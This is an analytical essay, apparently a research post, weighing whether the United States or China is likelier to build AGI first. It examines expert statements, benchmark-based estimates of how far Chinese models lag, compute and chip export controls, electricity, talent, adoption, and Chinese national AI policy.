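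Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, gave no probability. In his keynote he said that recent open-source releases might make people think Chinese models had surpassed American ones, but that the gap "might still be widening". (Geopolitechs translates this more mildly, as "may not have narrowed".) His reason was that most American models are closed. A Chinese model can be the best open model in the world and still be well behind them. On the panel he acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company laboratories, but thought younger Chinese researchers were much more willing to take risks. He also expected a new paradigm in 2026, because adding data and compute was bringing smaller returns, and said Zhipu was working hard to lead it.

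The fourth panellist, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared AI to the internet, which began in America but soon led to world-leading Chinese applications such as WeChat. He was most optimistic about consumer products. The comparison is a reasonable argument that China will make good use of AI, but it is weak evidence about who will build AGI, since WeChat came long after the internet was invented.

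### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two ways the AI race between the United States and China might look in 2028. The American company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by then, which it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

In the first scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and disrupted Chinese distillation of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so capabilities that appear in America in 2028 reach China in 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems that are good enough abroad.

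America is ahead in both descriptions. Anthropic writes that in the second world, democracies have no security advantage from AI despite having developed it first. The introduction is more alarming and describes Chinese companies catching up "and even overtaking America", but the full description of the scenario doesn't go that far. The two worlds differ mainly in the size of the American lead and in what China can do with a model that is nearly as good.

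Anthropic does not give either scenario a probability. It puts today's lead at "at least several months" and says such estimates are necessarily uncertain. It also cautions that "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. It expects a continuing contest to build the most capable models, adopt them at home, distribute them abroad, and stay politically stable while the economy changes.

The forecast of a growing lead depends on a feedback loop. A laboratory with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The resulting models can then do more of the research on their successors. If this is right, a lead in compute gradually becomes a lead in algorithms too. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have nevertheless stayed close by using smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, and that the American lead would widen if the US government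 put a stop to these practices.

The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is hard to dispute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that he believed computers containing the chips were being smuggled into the country, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. But his statement doesn't establish how much of China's AI progress depended on those chips.

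A bigger problem is that Anthropic describes only two of the four possible combinations of US policy and outcome. It pairs action with a long American lead and inaction with a short one. But Washington could tighten its controls and Chinese companies could keep up anyway, with better algorithms or their own chips. Or Washington could do nothing, and American companies could pull ahead because they have much more money. Anthropic's pairings assume that the policies work well, which critics of export controls dispute.

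*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, likens Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. This seems a little harsh. Anthropic does raise the objections that controls might speed up China's own chip industry and that scarcity might make Chinese laboratories more inventive, but it dismisses both quickly. On the second, it argues that efficiency gains have not made up for the compute shortage so far, which is close to what Lin told the audience in Beijing.

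### Altman, Hassabis and Schmidt

Other Western executives have also described a short lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2025 that American models were the best in the world, but that he didn't think they were ahead by a huge amount of time. That August, he told reporters that he was worried about China and that the contest had too many layers for a simple answer about who was ahead. For example, he said China could probably add computing capacity for running models more quickly than the United States, whatever the state of its research. Unlike Anthropic, he doubted that export controls would be a reliable solution.

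Demis Hassabis, the British head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind, closer than people had thought a year or two earlier. He did not think Chinese companies had yet shown they could invent something beyond the frontier, on the scale of the transformer. Yao gave almost the same assessment that month. They work for rival companies on different continents, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either opinion alone, although their views may not be fully independent because Yao used to work at OpenAI.

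Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has reduced his estimate of America's lead over China in AI. In 2024 he put it at two or three years. By October 2026 he put it at about six months, according to JawaPos' *Huang Peringatkan AS agar Tak Remehkan Tiongkok dalam Persaingan AI dan Cip* (2026) ("Huang warns the US not to underestimate China in AI and chips"). This doesn't necessarily mean that he expects China to win, because a six-month lead is enough if it lasts.

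### Jensen Huang

In November 2025, Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. He soon softened this in a statement, saying that China was "nanoseconds" behind America and that it was vital for America to win.

He later gave America more credit. At an Nvidia conference in Berlin on 21 October 2026, he called China a very serious competitor with an exceptional ability to manufacture at scale, but said America's leading laboratories, computing systems and infrastructure were still ahead, according to JawaPos. He had also dismissed the possibility that Chinese AI would drive out American companies.

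By December Huang was answering questions in Congress about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. In *I take full responsibility*, his prepared remarks to members of two House committees on 1 December, he said that "America must win the global AI competition". He also warned that restricting American suppliers could give companies such as Huawei a protected home market to grow in. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he repeated to the Senate that America must win, but omitted the Huawei warning from his list of principles. He told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

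It is hard to tell how far Huang has changed his mind about the likely winner, because someone could still believe his earlier forecast that "China is going to win" while wishing, as he now says, that "America must win." His policy position has changed less than his tone. He still wants the world to build its AI on American technology, although he now adds that national security must set the limits and that American buyers should get the best chips first. Both statements can be used to argue for letting Nvidia sell widely abroad.

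Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Huang said in an interview that it had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

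### Whether leaders stress the other country's strength

The impression that leaders in each country exaggerate the other's strength is about half true. Lin and Tang emphasised America's advantages, but Yao and Yang were optimistic about China. Altman and Schmidt stressed how close China was. Hassabis did too, but he doubted its ability to invent. Huang's emphasis has varied over time.

| Speaker | Main emphasis | Interest that could colour it |
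|---|---|---|
| Lin Junyang | America's advantage in compute | Alibaba wants more chips |
| Tang Jie | A gap that may be widening | Zhipu has new shareholders to impress, but also serves state customers and wants government help |
| Yao Shunyu | China's chance of leading | He had just taken a senior research job at Tencent |
| Anthropic | An American lead that Washington could lose | It competes with cheaper Chinese models and wants tighter export controls |
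| Sam Altman | A short American lead | OpenAI wanted light regulation and faster construction of data centres |
| Demis Hassabis | China close behind, but unproven as an inventor | Google competes with Chinese models, and its own researchers invented the transformer |
| Eric Schmidt | A lead of about six months | He invests in AI and defence companies |
| Jensen Huang | China as a formidable competitor | Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad |

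Leaders can use a rival's strength to justify almost any request, so which country they call strong isn't enough to show what they want. Anthropic and Huang both warn about China, but Anthropic concludes that Washington should sell it fewer chips, while Huang warns that restrictions help Huawei. In Beijing, after discussing the research gap, Tang suggested that the government could help give researchers more time for innovation, and Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for China's AGI industry.

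Chinese executives also had a reason not to admit publicly that a chip shortage was holding their companies back, because such admissions help Washington justify keeping its controls. Anthropic cites remarks like these as evidence that the controls work. Tang had a further reason to sound confident, because Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong. This makes his pessimism more believable, though he also wanted government support, which gave him a reason to sound pessimistic.

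A speaker's interest in a claim makes the claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose a chip seller would call China formidable 90% of the time if it were about to overtake America, and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who saw a 50% chance that this was about to happen should move only to about 53%. If the founder of a newly listed company would admit to a widening gap 40% of the time when it was real, and 10% of the time when it wasn't, a listener who started at 50% on that question should move to 80%. These numbers are invented, and the four-to-one ratio probably overstates the strength of Tang's statement as evidence. If a speaker would say the same thing either way, the listener should stay at 50%, and shouldn't go lower because the speaker has something to sell.

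Even if Alibaba's interests influenced Lin's forecast, outsiders can check his claim about compute against data on chip sales and data centres. Tang's belief that younger Chinese researchers are becoming bolder is much harder to check, but it matters at least as much if AGI requires a method that nobody has found yet.

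## The reasons experts give: model lag, chips, power and talent

The best American models are about six or seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and American companies have at least ten times as much compute. These are the main reasons for expecting the United States to build AGI first. The case for China is that its companies catch up quickly with far fewer chips, and the country has more electricity, many of the world's best researchers and perhaps a greater readiness to put AI to work. Some of these advantages would help a country profit from AGI more than they would help it get there first.

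### How a benchmark score becomes a lag

The most widely used estimate of the lag comes from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that every frontier model in that period has been American.

The first step in producing such a number is to put all models on one scale. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simple version, in which a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty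 and rises as ability exceeds difficulty by more. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

Epoch's version works with whole benchmarks and gives each one a second number that measures how sharply scores rise with ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains that this lets the index compare models that took different tests.

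The second step is to look up when American models reached the Chinese model's score. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for it. That score is just above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which was 5.3 months older, and below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months older, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Companies release models intermittently, so this lookup gives erratic results. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models gives a steadier figure of 6.1 months.

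Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so each point represents about 26 days of progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had scored 145.3 two months earlier. At that rate, the 8.7-point gap represents about seven and a half months of progress.

More recent estimates are similar or slightly lower. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. For open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 points. The frontier normally takes almost seven months to gain 8 points, but the lag could be shorter if closed models had just improved unusually fast. A sudden American advance can therefore create a large gap in ability while the lag in months still looks short.

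All of these lags measure how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. The race to AGI depends instead on how long a Chinese company would take to match an American AGI. Scaling01 estimated this kind of lag for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. If the trend for Chinese models continues, they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and Zhipu give a little under nine months, almost twice the five months or so by which Kimi K3 appeared to trail.

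### Why a few per cent can be several months

Other measures make the two countries look almost equal. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% mid-year, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The state-owned China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

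These figures are consistent with a lag of months. The 8.7-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max was 5.7% of Gemini's score, but it represented seven and a half months of progress. When the best models are improving quickly, even a small difference in score takes a while to make up.

The percentage can also be meaningless. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes ratings from the voting site Arena, also known as LMArena. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba had 1,449, a difference of 3.6%. But these ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference in points between two players matters. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 2.2% even though no model had changed. The 54-point difference is more useful, because it implies that voters would prefer the Anthropic model about 58% of the time. Many of those votes concern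 ordinary requests that both models handle well, so even this figure may be a poor guide to how they compare on the hardest work.

Easy tests have the same effect. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An average that includes many tests like the mathematics set will make the two models look nearly equal. On CAISI's combined scale they were 460 points apart, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek had an even chance.

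### Tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in cyberattack capability, which governments care about more than most benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with closed ones, but both open models it tested in 2026 were Chinese.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some that a data analyst could manage and others that would challenge a security expert. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two results give the range of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months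 of 2025.

The institute warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting a flaw in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20. These tests were preliminary and covered few tasks, but they suggest that Kimi K3 had caught up with February's American models and still trailed the newer ones.

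Zhipu later said GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that this is only one measure of hacking ability, and no independent party had verified the result.

### What distorts the lag

**Unreleased models.** Epoch dates a model by its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, although that number is a personal estimate. In one documented case, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

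**Benchmark-tuning.** Developers can train a model to do well on particular tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls this standard practice at a remarkable number of labs, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. Companies also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, but scaling01 noticed that the list had no cybersecurity or serious mathematics tests. Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

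CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek shows how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. The model looked about two months behind on the tests in DeepSeek's own report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI is part of a government that wants America to win, so its result should be treated with caution, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

**Distillation.** A Chinese model that learned from American ones has the abilities it shows, but its lag then shows how well China can follow rather than how quickly it would advance alone. Distillation can be very effective. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a larger model. But distilled models may do worse on work that benchmarks don't cover,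 so their scores can overstate their abilities.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that America's advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than this, because a lab that waits a few months can also buy training data more cheaply and avoid methods that have failed for others.

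Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data as a result, though it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, and the safeguards hold, the lag should grow noticeably in 2027. Tom's Hardware warned in late November that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

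| Measure | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Open and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and American models | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 and American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
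| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The last two rows concern the same model on the same day. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models are strongest. Its trend lines show China overtaking America in late 2027, while the ECI's trend lines never cross. Reactions to Kimi K3 varied as much. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The ECI seems the better guide to general ability because it accounts for each test's difficulty, but it still covers only what someone has thought to test.

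### From a lag to a probability

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how a lead of a few months might affect America's chance of developing AGI first. Suppose the number of months by which China reaches AGI after America follows a normal distribution whose mean is today's lead. America is first if this number is above zero, so its chance depends only on the lead divided by the standard deviation. With a lead of seven months and a standard deviation of 12 months, the ratio is 0.58 and the chance is 72%.

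| Average American lead | Standard deviation 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 75% | 63% | 57% |
| 7 months | 88% | 72% | 61% |
| 13 months | 98% | 86% | 71% |

The four-month row is close to the lowest estimates on the ECI. The 13-month row roughly matches IFP's estimate of the lead if China could not distil American models.

The standard deviation represents everything that could change the lead before AGI arrives, so it should be larger if AGI is further away. Using the same invented drift as before, about six months in a typical year, the standard deviation would be six months if AGI is one year away, 12 months if it is four years away and 24 months if it is 16 years away. Halving the standard deviation from 12 months to six raises the American chance by 16 percentage points, while cutting the lead from seven months to four lowers it by nine. The timing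 of AGI may therefore matter more to the forecast than exactly how far behind China is.

The calculation leaves out several factors that could matter more than its inputs. One is that the current lead comes from the current method of building AI, and a new method might erase it. If there is a 30% chance that AGI needs a new method, and both countries would then be equally likely to find it first, the 72% falls to about 65%.

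The feedback loop that Anthropic describes, in which AI speeds up its own development, would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that the gains from this loop may already be noticeable and will probably become much more important within a few years, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

The normal distribution also assumes that China could pass America as easily as it could fall further behind. Some observers compare China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leaders. Another report said that he wanted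 to avoid trouble with the White House. If these observers are right, the calculation's 28% for China is too high, at least until Chinese companies rely less on American models.

Finally, America might slow down deliberately. ChinaTalk argues that this might hardly change the balance, though many people assume China would take the lead. Its reasoning is that if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

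### Compute and chips

eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* gives Lin Junyang's estimate of the compute gap as "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. Independent estimates support the lower part of that range. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio between the two countries at ten in late 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A ratio near 100 might be right for research compute between some pairs of companies, but it looks too high for total compute.

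The case for America is that more compute allows larger models and more experiments, but the benefit grows slowly because each step in ability needs several times as much compute as the last. IFP's compute ratio of 16 is four doublings, so its 13-month lead works out at a little over three months per doubling. At that rate, Lin's range of 10 to 100 times would be worth between 11 and 22 months. Astral Codex Ten gives a higher estimate of one to two years for ten times as much compute. The six and a half months that IFP attributes to distillation equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

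The same arithmetic explains how a large gap in chip supply can produce a modest lead, and it means that China could double its compute and gain only about three months.

American export controls cause much of the shortage. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest. 80,000 Hours says America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of the controls.

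Chinese companies have a better supply of compute than this suggests, because they get so much of it from American chips:

- **Buying.** In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. Washington has also approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off.
- **Smuggling.** One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some of them under a made-up brand name.
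- **Renting.** This is the largest channel. Four engineers once flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

By the end of 2027, American chips are expected to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute. If China lost all of that, a 16-fold American lead in compute would become 48-fold, close to the 50-fold gap in production. On IFP's scale, that would add about five months to the American lead. This rough calculation mixes figures for different years, but it suggests that better enforcement could matter about as much as stopping distillation.

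Enforcement has sometimes worked. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. However, China's average lag has stayed at around half a year through several rounds of controls, so the controls have not visibly increased it. They may have stopped China from catching up, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them.

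The case for China rests on Lin's point that scarcity encourages efficiency. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI very tentatively estimates for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Developers with few chips also have more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of compute.

Epoch AI replies that efficiency only closes the gap if it helps the side with less compute more. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too, and R1 came after o1 had shown that reasoning models worked. Some innovations, including the transformer, also bring larger savings at larger scales. Epoch thinks copying and distillation narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably don't close it. It considers the American lead unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years. After that, China is more likely to catch up in chip production,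 which is another reason late AGI would be better for China than early AGI.

### Electricity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity much faster, so it could more easily power a huge number of data centres. Cheap electricity also helps make up for the lower energy efficiency of its domestic chips.

The counterargument is that electricity is useless without chips, and China is much shorter of them. An advanced AI chip uses very roughly two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra would need about 200 megawatts, which either country can supply.

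Power will matter more as data centres grow. Epoch AI expects American companies to have data centres with millions of chips soon, and at the same rate each million chips would need two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Permission to build may also become harder to get in America, where Noahpinion says data centres have become the main subject of local debate about AI. Electricity is therefore a weak reason to expect China to be first if AGI comes in the next few years, but a better reason to expect China to gain from AGI, because running many copies of a model uses power for as long as people want its work.

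### Talent and its movement

China educates more than half of the world's top AI researchers. It also produces 41% of the most important AI papers, by a measure Caixin Global cites from Stanford's report. If more Chinese researchers stay at home, as they have begun to, American labs will lose some of their best recruits.

So far America has been good at attracting and keeping AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, the large majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay is probably part of the reason. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salary is still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China. The inventions that changed the field most, such as the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, where researchers also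 have the most compute to test their ideas. Paper counts don't reflect the importance of these inventions, because one discovery can be worth more than thousands of smaller results.

Researchers can move between countries faster than chip factories can, and immigration policy directly affects whether they do. Noahpinion argues that the Trump administration could waste the American lead by pushing Chinese researchers out of the country. They would take their experience with them, and a few who understood an unpublished method could save a Chinese company months of work.

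China's large number of laboratories may also help. Gul argues that the group is harder to beat than any single company. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI needs a new idea, and each of three American companies has a 10% chance of finding it, while each of 12 Chinese companies has a 3% chance. The chance that at least one company succeeds is then 27% for America and 31% for China. But the argument only works if the Chinese companies try different things, because 12 companies copying the same American model would have little more chance of a discovery than one. Yao Shunyu complained that too few Chinese researchers bet on unproven methods.

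Apart from compute, talent is the most important input for developing AGI first. It matters less for which country gains most from AGI, because a country can use a finished model without the people who invented it.

### Speed of adoption

A country that trails in AI research might still benefit more from AI. Astral Codex Ten divides the race into compute, models and applications, and says China is most likely to dominate applications. On this view, a slightly worse model that already runs factories, robots and weapons could be more valuable than a better one that only answers questions. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a commission that advises Congress on China, similarly describes a race won through widespread use and steady improvement.

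Low prices help Chinese models to spread. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) ("Chinese AI closes the gap") reports that Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same website for an imaginary coffee company. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, but it cost only $4.35 with OpenAI's cheap model, so low prices are not unique to China. A San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, but its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

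The case for America is strong here too. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, compared the countries on funding, regulation, talent, adoption, models and compute, and found that China did not clearly lead on any of them. Chinese models have spread a lot since that comparison in May 2025. But the later dispute over cloud computing and small hospitals suggests that, in China as elsewhere, putting AI to use in factories and offices is harder than downloading a model.

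Adoption is mainly a reason to expect a country to benefit from AI, but it could also affect who develops AGI first. Customers provide revenue for more chips, and their use shows developers what to fix. American AI companies earn far more than Chinese ones, so revenue currently favors the United States. Adoption would matter more if AGI were defined to include physical work, because China leads in robots and its factories could supply the data needed to train them.

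### Could a third country be first?

A third country seems unlikely to build AGI first unless AGI is a long way off. Scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in trying. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral in France, was behind, though not hopelessly, when Epoch AI scored its Medium 3 model in May 2025. The model got 134.9, with a wide margin of error, and an American model had passed that score about eight months earlier. A leading OpenAI model was already 12 points higher. Mistral also has much less compute than the American companies.

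Britain's claim to be a contender is stronger than it may seem, because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher than any other model in Epoch's data for 2025. By the usual convention, though, an AGI built by DeepMind would count as American. A Gulf state could offer land, energy and capital, but it would need American permission to buy enough chips.

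Some smaller countries are more likely to influence who builds AGI than to build it themselves. The Netherlands controls the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips that American companies use. A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's production would hurt the United States more than China, because the American lead depends heavily on a steady supply of new chips.

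## Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

Calling AGI development a race assumes that the United States and China are both trying to get there first. Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI, but the evidence that the Chinese government wants to is much weaker. National policy seldom mentions AGI, and most of the government's numerical AI targets concern industry and everyday use. Officials included AGI in the five-year plan of March 2026, so their interest may be growing, but they have not announced a crash programme to build it before the United States.

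### A Chinese term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Wasil and Durgin started with this term when searching for Chinese statements about advanced AI. But 通用 also means "general-purpose", so the term can describe any system that does many jobs, including an ordinary chatbot. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the term is about how widely people can use a tool, while American definitions of AGI stress human-like intelligence. Translating the term as "AGI" can therefore make a routine sentence about language models read as a statement that China intends to build AGI.

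The term appears in some of the main national texts and is missing from others:

| Date | Text | Does 通用人工智能 appear? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Yes, in a passage on mathematical models and theory |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo | No |
| Spring 2023 | Statement from a Politburo meeting | Yes |
| April 2025 | Xi's second speech to the Politburo on AI | No |
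| August 2025 | "AI Plus" policy | No |
| March 2026 | Government work report for the year | No |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | Yes, in half a sentence |

### National policy from 2017 to 2025

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, China was to draw level with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some AI fields by 2025, and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is plainly an ambition to lead, but the numerical targets were commercial: an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth 10 trillion by 2030.

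Sources disagree on whether the plan also made AGI a goal. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) cites the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and treats it as the start of a long AGI policy. Spending from that period doesn't fit this reading very well. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about China's aims, puts the cost of a much-publicised AI "megaproject" at about $300 million, which the government divided among dozens of small research projects.

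In 2018, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI was a "key strategic lever" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. Jamestown argues that he was presupposing AGI, though he did not use the term. This claim is hard to test because a leader who only wanted better factories and weapons could have said the same thing.

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concedes that China's top leaders had never used the term before. But an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* soon explained it as the opposite of "specialised" AI, meaning systems that can do several kinds of task, and said such AI was at an early stage. The industry ministry then listed it as a priority in a funding round, next to humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects it described were data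 centres with 1,024 graphics chips each, about a hundredth of the size of the big American clusters of early 2025. The ministry did not take the Politburo's statement as an order to build superhuman AI, whatever the Politburo meant by it.

Xi's language grew more urgent after DeepSeek released R1. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, in Jamestown's translation. Four months later the State Council issued the "AI Plus" policy, which sets goals for putting AI into science, industry, consumer products and government by 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Chinese scholar Gong Ke said at Davos that the document does not mention AGI and that the government puts more emphasis on getting people to use AI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

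Jamestown reads the same document as a big step towards AGI because it promotes AI agents and large scientific models, which Jamestown calls "AGI-adjacent". By that standard, almost any ambitious AI policy would count. Officials in Beijing and Shanghai were already using the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) freely, so AI Plus could have used it too. But Gong noted that the document doesn't mention chips either, and nobody thinks the Chinese government is indifferent to chips. The omission of AGI shows what this policy was for, but it is only weak evidence of what the leaders want in the long run.

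### The five-year plan and after

The plan for 2026–2030 is the best official evidence that Beijing is interested in AGI. It encourages work on agents, robots and other kinds of AI, then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general AI". The Chinese wording is quoted here from a LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A full English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", although the Chinese sentence has no word for "actively".

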